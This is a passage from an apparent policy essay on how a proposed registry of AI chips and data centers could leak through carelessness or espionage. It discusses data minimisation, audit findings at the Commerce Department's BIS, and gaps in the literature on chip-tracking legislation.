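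A complete list of registered serial numbers, whether leaked or officially published, would also let black-market buyers check which chips the authorities didn't know about. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* points out that a developer could evade a registry by adding older, unregistered chips to a training run.

The owners and addresses of large sites could probably be public, which would leave fewer secrets to protect. The public version should then be a separate database that contains only those fields, unlike the one behind California's dashboard, which also held private data.

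Collecting less would help even more. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Chip Security Act, stresses that the bill would have companies, rather than the government, prove that their chips were in authorized places. A registry built this way could hold very little. By contrast, Scher and Thiergart describe records kept by data center operators that contain everything needed to repeat a training run, including the data and settings. Unlike a leaked list of chips, a leak of those records could give away a company's most valuable work.

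### Are population registers the wrong comparison?

Population registers may be too different from a compute registry to be a useful comparison. They have millions of subjects and thousands of users, and the people who steal from them usually want to commit fraud or sell the data. A compute registry would attract smugglers, competitors and foreign intelligence services.

The objection is right about enumeration and about leaks across hundreds of government websites, which is partly why mass lookup is at the bottom of the table. It matters less for the failures at the top, because the evidence that they are likely comes mainly from audits of the Commerce Department, and the closest precedent for a lost label is a list of facilities. The mistake with the Afghan spreadsheet would have been the same if its rows had described data centers.

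A more serious objection is that a capable spy might not need anyone to make a mistake. In the 2025 audit, BIS noticed the simulated attacks on two of its networks only after about nine days, when the auditors deliberately set off alarms, and it never detected the attacks on the third. Because a compute registry would interest foreign governments so much, espionage may well be a bigger danger to it than negligence. But limiting access, checking outgoing files and collecting less data would reduce the damage from both.

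### What the debate has overlooked

Few authors seem to have asked how a compute registry might leak through ordinary carelessness. Security arguments against tracking chips mostly concern the chips themselves. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that lawmakers could later require remote "kill switches" or other hardware controls. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that the Chip Security Act is not yet workable and risks doing more harm than good.

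Supporters have paid little attention to protecting the records either. *Policy Actions For Reliable And Robust AI Compute Governance*, a memo that urges the Commerce Department to register chips, says that verifying their location poses no privacy risk and needs no security backdoor. That may be true of the signal a chip sends, but the memo does not discuss who would protect the register. Convergence Analysis called chip registration widely discussed but little researched, and its summary of the drawbacks includes government overreach and objections from allies but not leaks. *OHGOOD* has a section on security, but it covers what adversaries could do with data the register had deliberately published or shared.

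BIS could fill part of this gap cheaply. Its auditors have already shown how to test a network with invented records, and they could use a made-up registry of 3,000 data centers the same way before any company files a real record.
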